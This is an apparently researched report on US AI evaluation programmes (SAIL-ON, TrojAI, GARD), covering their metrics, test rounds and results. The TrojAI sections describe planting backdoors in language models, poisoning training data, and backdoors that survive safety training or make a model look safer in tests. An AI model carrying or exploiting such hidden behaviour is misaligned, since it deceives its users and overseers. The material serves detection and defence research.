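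Suppose the baseline wins 80 percent of games before the change and 30 percent after it, while the SAIL-ON agent wins 60 percent after it. NRP (novelty reaction performance) is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so the agent kept three quarters of normal performance. PTI (performance task improvement) is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3), or about 0.67, where 0.5 would mean the two agents did equally well. The testers needed both measures because an agent that wins 2 percent of games when the baseline wins none gets a perfect PTI of 1, but its NRP is 0.025.

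One test domain was a simulator of Angry Birds, a game in which the player fires birds from a slingshot at pigs protected by blocks. A team built NovPhy, a set of changes to the game's physics, and tested several AI agents and people on it. The agents had become better at detecting and adapting to changes, but people still outperformed them. The comparison with people is a useful check on the ratios, which compare an agent only with other software.

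Some of the programme's broader findings were unexpected. Agents sometimes coped with a change they hadn't detected, because their method didn't depend on what had changed. For instance, an Angry Birds agent that corrects its aim after each miss could handle weaker gravity without modelling gravity. Teams also developed ways for an agent to describe what had changed, but the descriptions did little to help it adapt.

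Holder and colleagues also report that there is still no clear way to tell in advance how difficult a task will be. The solicitation had explicitly sought one, calling for an accepted theory of novelty with measures that match the difficulty for AI systems. Early in the programme, a researcher on the Monopoly team said in USC ISI's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* that "there is no science of novelty". By its end, the programme had produced a tested experimental method and a shared list of novelty types, which is a good start on such a science.

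### What is new to a model trained on the web?

SAIL-ON's testers could tell what was new to an agent because they knew what it had practised on, whereas people who test LLMs rarely know what the models were trained on. Several of the chess examples already exist as chess variants. Swapping the rooks and bishops gives one of the 960 starting positions in Chess960, players have experimented with wider boards for centuries, and captured pieces return to the board in crazyhouse. An LLM trained on much of the web has probably processed descriptions of all of these.

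A model can correctly summarise the chess variant crazyhouse and still lose when its rules take effect unannounced halfway through a game. A newly invented rule may be easy to handle, despite being absent from the training data, because it resembles many others. Being absent from the training data is therefore different from being disruptive to the model. SAIL-ON could mostly treat the two as the same because its agents had such narrow experience.

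DARPA's definition of novelty depends on assumptions, so it doesn't settle what counts as novel for a chatbot. The designer of a Monopoly agent assumes a fixed board and fixed rules, and a tester can violate those assumptions one at a time. A chatbot's developers expect people to bring it almost any task, so it is hard to say which assumption a strange request would violate.

Surprises also become harder to keep secret, because once testers publish them, the text may end up in the next model's training data. SAIL-ON hid its surprises from the agents' builders, but Holder and colleagues acknowledge that this made it difficult for outside reviewers to verify the results. A tester today could generate random rule changes after a model is finished and measure how far its performance falls, which would preserve the most useful part of the SAIL-ON trial. Finding a fair baseline would be harder,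 because SAIL-ON trained its baseline on the same practice games, and few testers could afford to do that with an LLM.

### The goals after 2022

SAIL-ON's goals did not change, judging by an article its own manager helped to write. In it, Holder and colleagues list essentially the same three goals as the solicitation: principles for characterising novelty, agents that act effectively in open worlds, and demonstrations in several domains. ChatGPT appeared in month 38 of the programme's planned 42, and they describe LLMs as one of AI's recent successes and a promising direction for later research. The teams revised the list of novelty types several times, as the solicitation required. The solicitation also allowed for relaxing targets at mid-term evaluations if they proved too ambitious.

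There is less evidence on Assured Autonomy. In May 2022, a month after the programme was due to end, *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a page from the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, still gave the goal as continual assurance for physical systems with learned components. William Martin was in charge by then. It isn't established whether DARPA later changed the goal.

Both programmes' goals arguably became outdated. The teams worked on vehicles, games and image recognition until the end, while the systems that most needed assurance became far too large to verify and too general for anyone to define what would be novel to them. If robot makers replace small controllers with general-purpose models, Assured Autonomy's proofs will become less useful even for their original purpose.

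On the other reading, the goals are still valid because designers of aircraft and robots have reasons to keep learned components small. A small network can run on modest hardware, and its makers can offer the kind of evidence that aviation authorities ask for before approval. Collins Aerospace supplied the 2026 competition with three networks, none larger than 262,000 parameters, that estimate how long an aircraft part will last. Seven tools solved all 62 problems. Research funding has also continued, partly from DARPA's ANSR programme, which combines symbolic reasoning with machine learning. But Collins describes its networks as a use case for future avionics, so they are better evidence of demand for small learned components than of their current use.

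The two readings are compatible for Assured Autonomy, because a goal can expire with its programme and still be worth pursuing. The programme's goal covered physical systems with learned components, so the arrival of chatbots did not enlarge what it had promised. SAIL-ON had promised AI systems that act effectively in open worlds, a much broader goal that now also covers LLM agents that browse the web and write software. If SAIL-ON had continued testing on Monopoly and Angry Birds for another two years, its goal would have narrowed. It finished in 2023, before LLM agents of this kind were common, so "expired" is the better description.

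## How TrojAI's goals moved from traffic signs to language models

IARPA set up TrojAI to find trojans in finished AI models, and the first test models classified traffic signs. Unlike SAIL-ON, which kept its original goals until it ended, TrojAI changed what it tested nearly every year and added a second goal in 2022. By the last rounds, research teams were trying to remove trojans from LLMs.

The U.S. Army Research Office, which issued the solicitation with IARPA in May 2019, planned a two-year effort. The budget would support eight to ten senior researchers for a fifth of their time, along with 16 to 20 graduate students and postdocs. They were to write software that examines an AI model and returns the probability that it contains a trojan. The more obvious defence, guarding the training data, is often impractical because some datasets have a billion entries, too many for anyone to check,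 and many organisations use models that somebody else trained. The software therefore had to judge the model itself, without its training data or human help.

### Halfway between guessing and perfection

The agencies wanted each stage to be harder than the one before. For the first, they planned 100 test models that sort small images into five classes. Half would have a trojan, always triggered by a single-colour polygon with at most 12 sides somewhere on the classified object. Researchers could practise on about 1,000 similar models with the answers supplied.

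The solicitation outlined six possible stages. In the second, only 2 percent of the models would have trojans. In the third, researchers would get just three practice models, all clean. The fifth would move to audio and the sixth to text. If researchers solved classification as a whole, later stages might use models that answer questions or play games. A new stage could begin once researchers had met the target for the current one, so there might be anywhere from one stage to "a large number".

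The target was always to close half the distance between random guessing and perfect performance, measured by the log score. For a single model, the score is

−[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the software's probability that the model has a trojan, and *y* is 1 if it has one and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the average over all test models, and a lower score is better.

If half the models have trojans and the software has no information about any of them, its best forecast is 0.5 every time, which scores −ln 0.5 = 0.693 whether or not there is a trojan. A perfect score is 0, so the halfway point is 0.693/2 = 0.347. Software that always gave the right answer a probability of 0.71 would score just under 0.347.

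With trojans in 2 percent of the models, the best forecast without inspecting a model is a 0.02 probability that it has a trojan. The log loss of that forecast is −ln 0.02 = 3.91 on each trojaned model and −ln 0.98 = 0.020 on each clean one. The average is 0.02 × 3.91 + 0.98 × 0.020 = 0.098, and the target is half of that, 0.049. Neither figure depends on what the models do, so the same target could apply to models that handle traffic signs or text.

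### The rounds, from 2020 to 2024

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, ran the test server and a public leaderboard. The table shows how the test material changed in seven of the rounds. The model counts come from Reese and colleagues and include practice models. The average sizes are calculated from their totals.

| Round | What the models did | Models | Average size |
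|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Sorted traffic signs | 1,200 | 103 MB |
| March 2021 | Judged the sentiment of a text | 2,664 | 13 MB |
| September 2021 | Answered questions about a text | 840 | 325 MB |
| August 2022 | Located objects in a picture | 432 | 149 MB |
| July 2023 | Crossed a grid without touching lava | 714 | 0.3 MB |
| April 2024 | Continued a text (LLMs) | 24 | 12,700 MB |
| October 2024 | Followed instructions (LLMs, for repair) | 23 | 8,400 MB |

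The first round stayed very close to the solicitation. NIST's *image-classification-jun2020* describes how the testers pasted invented traffic signs onto road scenes and varied the weather, viewing angle and background. A software bug left six supposedly trojaned models without any trigger. According to *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), a notice to participants, several teams beat the target on a further set of hidden models, and the testers began preparing the second round.

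After three more image rounds, the programme turned to text. TrojAI's *Round5 is Now Live* (2021) announced the change that February. This round already used language models, but only to turn each text into numbers. NIST's *nlp-sentiment-classification-mar2021* explains that BERT, GPT-2 or DistilBERT did this step, and a small added classifier used the numbers to judge the text's sentiment. The language models stayed fixed, so any trojan had to be in the classifier.

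By September 2021, the programme had reached question answering, even though researchers hadn't solved classification as a whole, which was the solicitation's condition for moving on to it. A detection method that worked on images often failed on text, and the teams had to do a lot of new work for each domain. If TrojAI had waited for researchers to solve classification, it would probably have stayed on image and sentiment classifiers until the programme ended.

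The object-detection rounds, which began in the summer of 2022, introduced new kinds of harm. Object-detection models draw boxes around the things they recognise, and a trigger could make a model miss one zebra in a herd while finding all the others. Other rounds used models that detect malicious PDF files, Android apps or network traffic.

TrojAI added game-playing agents in 2023, starting with LavaWorld, the grid game described earlier. A trojaned agent headed for the lava when its trigger appeared. At first the trigger was a change to the numbers the agent received about its surroundings, so a real attacker would have had to tamper with the signal between sensor and model. In the next round, the trigger was five lava squares in a cross, which could occur in an ordinary game, though rarely. Majurski (2023) told participants in *rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023 is now Live on the Leaderboard*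 that they would start with a single example model.

### What LLaMA made possible

The testers need a model's weights to plant a trojan in it. Reese and colleagues credit Meta's release of LLaMA with making work on LLMs possible. The first LLM round opened 14 months after that release and nearly four years after GPT-3 came out.

For that round, the testers further trained copies of the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, LLaMA's successor. According to NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, they adjusted all the weights in half of the models and used LoRA, which uses less computation and trains a small set of additional weights, in the other half. Participants received only two practice models, both trojaned, and had to find clean ones online.

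The trojans were still simple. When the prompt contained a certain word or phrase, the model gave a fixed response. Models that had memorised fixed phrases were too easy to detect, so the testers later trained LLMs to change the content of their answers instead. One such model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised an invented product. It could make up new adverts to suit the question, a behaviour quite unlike mistaking a stop sign for a speed-limit sign.

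LLMs remained a small part of the programme. They account for 194 of the 19,264 models the testers produced across all rounds, or 1 percent, though they take up a quarter of the storage.

### Repair as a second goal

IARPA extended TrojAI in 2022. The second phase applied detection to more kinds of AI and added what Reese and colleagues call mitigation, which means removing a trojan while keeping the model useful. An organisation that has paid for an expensive model may want to repair it rather than discard it when a detector raises an alarm. Reese and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for mitigation. They cite work by Shafi Goldwasser and others on undetectable backdoors, and suggest that mitigation may avoid some of the difficulties of perfect detection.

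From the start, TrojAI's solicitation allowed for a move from images to text. It covered only the detection of trojans, however, so adding repair changed the programme's goal. IARPA's web page for the programme still gives the goal as software that detects trojans before deployment and doesn't mention repair, so anyone relying on that page would miss the change.

TrojAI was slow to start testing repair. SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, an article based on an interview with programme manager Kristopher Reese, describes the second phase as the one for fixing trojans. But NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists 18 test rounds from July 2022 onwards, and only two were for repair. The first, on image classifiers, was in June 2024. The second, on LLMs, was in October 2024, two months before the research teams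 finished.

A repair round needs a different score from a detection round. A team can remove any trojan by wrecking the model, so the score has to cover both the trojan and the model's general ability. For LLMs, the testers used

Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / (ASR before) × (MMLU after) / (MMLU before)

ASR is the attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts that produce the attacker's intended result. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Suppose a trigger works on 80 percent of prompts before the repair and 20 percent after it, while the MMLU score drops from 60 to 54 percent. Fidelity is then 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675.

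A team that leaves the model unchanged gets 0, as it should. But the measure is too lenient on a team that ruins the model. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that has lost all its knowledge still gets about 25 percent right by guessing. If its trojan is gone too, its fidelity is 1 × 25/60, or about 0.42. A fairer version would subtract the 25 percent before comparing the MMLU scores.

NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024* describes the LLM repair round. The testers planted trojans in two published models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion. The trojans worked roughly 50, 80 or 95 percent of the time. The repair software could examine the model but not the prompts the testers would later use to check it.

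### Why the log score was not enough

In the early rounds, the log score penalised many detectors that were fairly good at telling trojaned models from clean ones but expressed too much or too little confidence. Giving a clean model a 0.9 probability of being trojaned incurred a penalty of −ln 0.1 = 2.3, while 0.999 incurred 6.9 and 1.0 an infinite penalty. All three are the same mistake if the user only wants a yes or no. Teams learned to cap their forecasts to avoid the worst penalties, and adjusting probabilities took up a lot of time they could have spent on finding trojans.

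The programme therefore turned to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random trojaned model above a random clean one. This measure depends only on the order of the forecasts, so overconfidence does not lower the score. Reese and colleagues are inconsistent about how far the change went. Their chapter on testing calls ROC-AUC the new primary measure, but their conclusions describe a focus on both measures.

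ROC-AUC and log score can disagree sharply. A detector that gave every trojaned model a probability of 0.51 and every clean one 0.50 would have a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0, but with equal numbers of each, its log score would be 0.68, hardly better than guessing. The solicitation's halfway target therefore has no exact equivalent in ROC-AUC, and results from rounds that emphasised different measures are hard to compare.

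ROC-AUC also doesn't reflect how common trojans are, which affects how far a user can trust an alarm. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean ones. If half of 1,000 models have trojans, it raises 500 alarms, of which 450 are right. If 2 percent have trojans, it raises 116 alarms, of which only 18 are right. The solicitation had planned for trojans this rare, but about half of the models the testers built had one, so TrojAI can't have done much testing at 2 percent. Trojans may be rarer still in practice, since the programme's teams found no coordinated attacks when they tried their detection methods on models from public repositories.

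### Making room for LLMs on the test machine

The 2019 rules suited small models. The performers' software had 24 hours on one machine to check the whole test set. That averaged about 14 minutes for each of 100 models, or 86 seconds for each of the 1,000 planned for later stages, though the software could check several at once. The machine would have a graphics processor with 16 GB of memory, as well as 1.5 TB of temporary disk space. A thousand traffic-sign classifiers take up only about 100 GB.

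An LLM with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 GB. It would have fitted on the processor, leaving only 2 GB for the detector's calculations and no room for a second model. A thousand such models would need 14 TB, more than nine times the disk space. The testers could have copied models over in batches to get round the disk limit. Time was a bigger problem, because a detector that searches for a trigger has to run the model many times, and an LLM can't be run many times in 86 seconds.

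The first test server had processors with 32 GB of memory, twice what the solicitation specified, and NIST later replaced them with 40 GB ones. NIST's *System Architecture* gives a longer time limit of 36 hours. It still lists 1.5 TB of disk space, though Reese and colleagues put it at 4 TB.

These changes alone would not have been enough, since 36 hours divided among 1,000 models is only 130 seconds each. The testers mainly solved the problem by using far fewer models. In April 2024, NIST allowed 30 minutes for each of 12 test models, or six hours in total, and for the repair round it allowed an hour for each of 21 models. Either round would have fitted into the original 24 hours.

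Such small test sets ruled out some of the tests the solicitation had planned, including those in which trojans were rare. If 2 percent of LLMs had trojans, a random set of 12 would contain none about 78 percent of the time. A test with rare trojans needs hundreds of models, and the programme never had that many LLMs with trojans it could check.

### Where the testing stopped

Reese and colleagues list audio and speech, models with more than 7 billion parameters, reasoning models and AI agents among the areas that TrojAI covered only partly or not at all. The size limit is approximate, since the repair round included a model with 8 billion parameters and they put the largest at 9 billion. GPT-3, which came out in the same month as the first traffic-sign round, was about 20 times larger than that largest model.

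Surprisingly, no round covered audio, although it was the fifth of the solicitation's six example stages. Three rounds covered LLMs, which the solicitation didn't mention.

Reese and colleagues call TrojAI's work on sophisticated trojans introductory, even for the LLMs the programme did test. They had little opportunity to study trojans planted while developers train a model to follow instructions or train it on human feedback, two steps that turn a text predictor into a chatbot.

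In an early attempt to study deceptive agents, the testers tried to produce a "treacherous turn", Nick Bostrom's term for an AI behaving well only until its overseers can no longer stop it. They built simple games that rewarded such a turn, but no agent developed one by itself. The testers could easily plant similar behaviour by poisoning the training data. The agents were tiny, so their failure to develop a treacherous turn is weak evidence about agents built on LLMs.

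Looking back on how the threats had grown, Reese and colleagues write that TrojAI felt as if it was "ending too soon", though other programmes at DARPA and IARPA planned to continue the work. By the time the research teams finished, TrojAI had lasted more than twice the two years originally planned.

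## What TrojAI found when its detectors met language models

TrojAI's research teams tried many ways of finding trojans but mostly settled on two. In weight analysis, a detector examines a model's parameters without running it. In trigger inversion, it runs the model repeatedly to search for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. Both methods worked well on most of the programme's smaller models. On LLMs, the best detectors had perfect scores in April 2024 but did little better than guessing that October. The difference probably had a lot to do with how the testers built the trojans.

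### Weight analysis

Training a trojan into a model changes its weights, and weight analysis is a search for traces of that change. A typical detector works like this:

1. Collect many models of the same kind, some clean and some trojaned, and label them.
2. If they all started from one published model, subtract its weights so that only the later changes remain.
3. Reduce each model to a list of numbers, such as the smallest, largest and average weight in every layer.
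4. Train a small classifier to tell the clean lists from the trojaned ones, then use it on new models.

Sometimes a single statistic is enough. The last layer of an image classifier has one row of weights for each class. If a trojan turns any triggered picture into a "speed limit", that class has to accept a much wider range of pictures than the others, which tends to make its row sum unusually large. A team at the University of California San Diego looked for this with Dixon's Q-test. Suppose the row sums for five classes are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.0. The test divides the gap next to the suspicious value by the whole range:

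Q = (3.0 − 1.2) / (3.0 − 0.9) = 0.86

With five ordinary values, Q would exceed about 0.71 only 5 percent of the time, so the detector would flag this model.

Comparing weights position by position is harder, because two networks can behave identically even if their neurons are in a different order. One remedy is to sort the weights in each layer by size. For a set of digit classifiers trained from scratch, sorting raised a detector's ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. But when the models came from the same original, their positions still matched and sorting discarded that information, which lowered the score from 1.0 to 0.80 for one design.

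The method is harder to use on large models because a trojan can spread over more weights, changing each one less. Reese and colleagues found that detection became less accurate as models grew, although they warn that other differences between the models may have contributed. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) describes a search for a weight signature that earlier researchers had found in image models. The signature did not appear in trojaned language models that classify code, probably because these models were much larger and their triggers subtler.

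The detector also needs many labelled models to learn from. Training it was feasible with a thousand traffic-sign classifiers, but no LLM round had more than 12 practice models.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion needs far fewer example models but much more computing. For an image classifier, the detector does the following:

1. Pick a class that an attacker might want, such as "speed limit".
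2. Put a patch on clean pictures of other signs and run the model.
3. Calculate how a small change to each pixel of the patch would affect the score for the chosen class, and adjust the patch accordingly.
4. Repeat until the patch works or stops improving.
5. Do the same for the other classes and compare the patches.

The detector tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

average of [−ln *p*(chosen class)] + λ × (size of patch)

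Here *p* is the probability that the model gives the chosen class when the patch is present, and λ sets the penalty for a large patch. In a clean model, it usually takes a large patch to make the model classify every stop sign as a speed limit sign. If a tiny patch is enough for even one class, the model probably has a trojan.

Clean models can also have weaknesses that a small patch exploits, and false alarms were a problem throughout the programme. Scanning also took too long. Existing scanners for object detectors took an average of 50 hours per model, when the limit was ten minutes. A team led by Purdue University cut the time to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising parts of each picture.

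The table gives the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each method in the rounds named.

| Type of model | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 0.99 (September 2022) | 0.86 (September 2022) |
| Object detectors | 0.75 (February 2023) | 0.93 (February 2023) |
| Question-answering models | 0.97 (August 2023) | 0.92 (September 2021) |

Results varied considerably between rounds. Both methods reached 0.96 on the August 2022 object detectors, for example. The two question-answering results come from different rounds, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, both methods could handle text when the models were small and did one task.

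### Searching for words

Trigger inversion is harder for text than for images because a detector can't change a word by small amounts, as it can a pixel's colour. Trying every phrase is also impractical, because BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 28 trillion three-token triggers.

The Purdue team's solution was to begin with a blend of all the tokens and gradually force the detector to choose. Each token *i* has an adjustable number *z*ᵢ, and its share of the blend is

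*w*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

*T* is called the temperature. If there are three tokens with *z* values of 2, 1 and 0, their shares at *T* = 1 are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the detector can still shift weight between tokens in small steps. At *T* = 0.2, the first token has 99 percent of the blend. Starting at such a low temperature would often trap the search on a poor choice, so the team adjusted the temperature during the search.

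With an LLM, the harmful output is unknown too, and there is no short list of classes to try. The Purdue team's BAIT method therefore searches for the attacker's response instead of the trigger. It adds a possible first token of the response to each of a set of ordinary prompts and checks how confidently the model continues. After most first tokens, the likely continuation depends on the prompt. But if the token begins a fixed response that the model has memorised, the model tends to continue with the same words whatever the prompt. The detector only has to try each token in the vocabulary, so it needs tens of thousands of attempts instead of trillions.

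In the team's own tests on 125 LLMs, about half of them trojaned, BAIT averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.98. Five older search methods that the team adapted for comparison averaged 0.61.

Finding a phrase that produces bad output doesn't prove that somebody planted it. In a 2023 contest, participants knew the harmful outputs and had to recover the triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that finding text that produced those outputs was much easier than recovering the planted triggers. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion using TrojAI models. Its detector separates real triggers from strings that merely resemble them, partly by rewording the prompt around each suspected trigger, and the paper calls this verification step critical. Some of the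 researchers work at Peraton Labs, which took part in TrojAI, so their work isn't fully independent of the programme.

### Perfect scores on 12 models

In the April 2024 round, four teams' detectors achieved a ROC-AUC of 1.0, meaning that they ranked every trojaned LLM above every clean one. This is unlikely to be luck, because if six of the 12 test models had trojans, a random ranking would have only a 1 in 924 chance of being perfect. Two of the detectors had log scores of 0.28 and 0.32, which would also have beaten the 2019 solicitation's target of 0.347 for a half-trojaned test set.

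The trojans were unusually easy to find, however. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". A model trained on it would complete the phrase when given only "mercury", because the three words had appeared together so often in training. The responses were also fixed, which BAIT relies on.

The testers also selected the models, admitting a trojaned LLM only if each of its triggers worked more than 95 percent of the time and it scored above 38 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They trained 209 models for the round and used 24, including the practice set. According to the page on leftover models in NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, some of the unused models were extras and others failed the accuracy or attack-success requirements.

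These rules made sense because it is debatable whether a model has a trojan if its trigger almost never works, and a detector that calls such a model clean has hardly made a mistake. But an attacker may not need a reliable trigger. One that works 30 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of working at least once in ten independent attempts.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, part of the test team, therefore tried the detectors on 12 models that met the MMLU requirement but whose triggers had all fallen short of 95 percent. The four detectors that had earned perfect scores in the official round gave very different results, and the worst did about as well as guessing. So a perfect score there did not guarantee success on models just outside the admission rules, though 12 models are too few to show how quickly detection deteriorates as triggers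 weaken.

Detectors did much better in a similar test on question-answering models. Their ROC-AUC typically fell by less than 0.05, even though most of the weaker trojans scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a measure for which the official round required 0.75. Strict admission rules therefore don't always inflate a detector's score, but finding out whether they have requires testing the rejected models.

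A milestone such as "ROC-AUC of 0.95 on language models" doesn't specify which trojans count. The test team decides that later, when it chooses which models to include. It may have sound technical reasons for including only models with reliable triggers, but doing so can make the task easier while the target stays the same.

### From perfect to obsolete

The next test of detection on LLMs came in October 2024, with 136 test models. The detectors' ROC-AUC was below 0.6. Their log scores were above 1.0, worse than the 0.693 they would have got by always answering 0.5, so they were often confidently wrong. Reese and colleagues considered the results too poor to analyse further and don't establish the cause. One likely reason is that the testers had switched from trojans that produce a fixed response to trojans that change the content of an answer, such as the one in the model that advertises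 invented products. A detector that searches for one memorised sentence would be likely to miss these.

In their summary, Reese and colleagues write that LLMs make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The four perfect scores are consistent with this warning because the April detectors faced a different problem. They examined altered copies of one published model with 7 billion parameters, with full access to the weights, and looked for set phrases that nearly always triggered the trojan. The warning is about much larger models and triggers that aren't phrases. Researchers have already planted trojans that respond to a topic, such as computer science, and others may depend on the course of a conversation.

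The word "traditional" also matters, because BAIT did well where the older methods it was compared with did poorly. Its designers used a weakness particular to models that predict the next token. Even so, "obsolete" is probably too strong for organisations that use small classifiers, on which the older detectors still work.

### Looking for the trojan at work

Even when a detector can't find a trigger in advance, it may be possible to notice a trojan when it activates. The Software Engineering Institute tested this on 40 of the LLMs trained for the April round, including some that the testers had rejected. The researchers recorded the model's activations after each layer, with and without a trigger in the prompt. They then built a linear probe, one of the simplest possible classifiers:

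*d* = (average activation when the trojan is active) − (average activation otherwise)

score = *d* · *h*

Here *h* is the activation for a new prompt. A high score means that it resembles the examples with an active trojan.

The probe's ROC-AUC at the best layer for each trojan had a mean of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. To check that the probe wasn't just recognising the trigger's last word, the researchers repeated the test with that word in the clean prompts too, and the best scores hardly changed. Most probes reached nearly their full accuracy by the fourth of the model's 32 layers.

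The results depended on how the testers had trained the trojan. The mean best score was 0.998 when the attacker's response always came straight after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later in the text. Model size can't explain the difference, because all the models had the same design.

Such a probe could help monitor a model in use, but it doesn't solve TrojAI's original problem. The researchers needed examples of the active trojan to build the probe, and a customer who suspects that a model contains a trojan doesn't have any.

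They also tried sparse autoencoders, which need no such examples. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe each activation using a few features from a large set, which researchers can try to interpret. The team trained 12 of them, each with 16,384 features, one for every layer of a small question-answering model. Some features corresponded to recognisable ideas, such as quantity or music. The trojan's trigger was the word "playfully", and the team hoped it would activate features that ordinary text did not.

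The researchers compared a clean model and a trojaned one on text with the trigger, text with the harmless word "talkative", and text with neither. In several layers, the autoencoder features of the trojaned model overlapped less between triggered and ordinary text than those of the clean model did. But the trojaned model also showed less overlap between harmless texts, so the researchers couldn't attribute the difference to the trojan. The method failed on one pair of models, and training the autoencoders differently might work.

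### Trojans that nobody planted

Some false alarms pointed to real weaknesses. A model may learn a misleading shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural trojans when they produce harmful behaviour that an attacker could exploit. In one of their examples, a model that associates soccer fields with schools might mistake a military base for a school if someone builds a soccer field there.

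The test team looked for such weaknesses in a satellite-image classifier that was 67 percent accurate. Its error rate for military facilities was very different in images taken between 8 and 9 a.m. than in those taken at other times. The researchers call this work exploratory. They suspected that models with more of these weaknesses would also trigger more false alarms, but left a direct test to later research.

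Far less is known about natural trojans in LLMs. Reese and colleagues present a study under that heading, but it examined trojans that researchers had planted. It measured attention, which is roughly how much a model draws on each earlier word as it processes a text. In a trojaned Llama 2, the trigger received a lot of attention, but the researchers tested only one question, with and without the trigger. A comparison of clean and trojaned versions of Gemma 2 was somewhat more informative. Across five prompts per trigger, each trojaned version gave more attention to its own trigger than the other versions did.

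That is useful for understanding planted trojans, but it doesn't show whether ordinary training gives LLMs similar weaknesses, or whether a detector could tell those weaknesses from sabotage. The distinction may matter less to a customer than it did to the programme, since both can make a model unsafe.

### Repair barely beat doing nothing

Repair also worked much better on image classifiers than on LLMs. A team led by the research institute SRI used 288 labelled classifiers to learn how to correct a model's activations while it runs. In the image repair round, its method scored either 0.94 or 0.97 out of 1 for fidelity, which measures how well a method removes a trojan without harming the model. The final report gives both figures in different passages.

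The best fidelity in the LLM repair round was 0.52, which overstates how well the repair worked. Some of the test models were clean, and for those the testers set the trojan part of the score to 1, so a clean model that the software left unchanged received full marks. The leaderboard averages imply that 9 of the 21 models were clean, so software that changed nothing would have scored 9/21, or 0.43.

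Triggers still worked 66 percent of the time on average after the best team's repairs, compared with 76 percent after repairs by NIST's example software. Another entry lowered the rate to about 41 percent, but its models' MMLU scores fell to 25 percent, no better than guessing, and its fidelity was only 0.30.

One obstacle was that teams had only two LLMs to learn from. Another may be that trojans in LLMs are hard to remove. Reese and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues found that planted behaviour could survive several kinds of safety training. One kind, which trains a model on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour, sometimes taught it to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it appeared safer in tests while the trojan remained.

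Later work on repairing trojaned models has had some success. Anti-BAD, a contest on defending trojaned language models, ran its development phase from November 2025 to January 2026. The winning entry scored higher overall than reference models trained on clean data (87.45). But the organisers' baseline method, which averages the weights of several trojaned models, also beat the clean reference on two of the six tasks, although its overall score was lower (81.15). A high score in the contest therefore isn't proof that a model is free of trojans.

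Preventing trojans by checking the training data is no easier than it was in 2019. Reese and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers tampered with 0.1 percent of the text used for a model's initial training. Three of the four kinds of harmful behaviour they tried persisted after later training to make the model helpful and safe. For the simplest kind, which makes the model useless when the trigger appears, tampering with 0.001 percent was enough, an amount that a buyer who samples the training data could easily miss.

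Companies still work on scanning finished LLMs, but as one safeguard among several. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends combining scanning with a secure development process, attempts to break the model before release, and monitoring afterwards. Microsoft considers it relatively straightforward to test for known behaviour and much harder to gain assurance against unknown manipulation. TrojAI's two LLM detection rounds fit that pattern, since detectors did well when their developers knew roughly what sort of trojan to expect.

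## DARPA's GARD programme and its numerical targets for robustness

DARPA's GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) dealt mostly with attackers who tamper with a model's image or audio inputs, whereas TrojAI's teams looked for sabotage inside finished models. When DARPA announced the programme in February 2019, it gave the example of a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car's software misread it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The agency wanted defences that would work against whole categories of attack, and it set numerical targets for them up to four years ahead. Before the four years were over, researchers were using similar attacks on chatbots, which the targets did not cover.

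### Images first, text optional

In its solicitation, DARPA said defenders were losing an arms race with attackers. Most defences worked only against particular attacks, and attackers kept finding ways round them. Some theorists suspected that deep neural networks would always be open to attack. GARD therefore had three objectives: a theory of why models are vulnerable, general defences based on that theory, and a testbed for evaluating the defences in realistic scenarios.

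Every team that built defences had to protect models that process still images, and also had to choose sound, video or both. Text was only an optional extra, along with infrared and LIDAR (laser scanning). The main programme came closest to language with limited-vocabulary speech recognition, which teams working on sound would face in the later phases.

The tests were to become harder over the 48 months. Phase 1 used one sensor at a time, such as a single camera. Phase 2 added multiple cameras or microphones, combinations of attacks, and backdoors. In Phase 3, models would combine different kinds of input, such as sound and video, and attacks would be white-box, meaning the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. Each phase also needed at least one test in the physical world, because a defence that only protects the digital image can't stop an attack such as a sticker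 on a street sign.

Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one of the teams, with Intel as the prime contractor, and another team was at the University of Maryland. The university's computing institute, UMIACS, said in its announcement *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks* that the Maryland researchers also wanted mathematical proofs that certain attacks could not get through. DARPA barred any organisation that built defences from also building the testbed.

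### Four accuracies and two ratios

GARD's two main measures compare four accuracies on the same task:

- **N** is the model's accuracy with no attack and no defence.
- **P** is its accuracy under attack with no defence.
- **B** is its accuracy under attack with an existing defence, the baseline.
- **M** is its accuracy under attack with the new defence.

The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence recovers:

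DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

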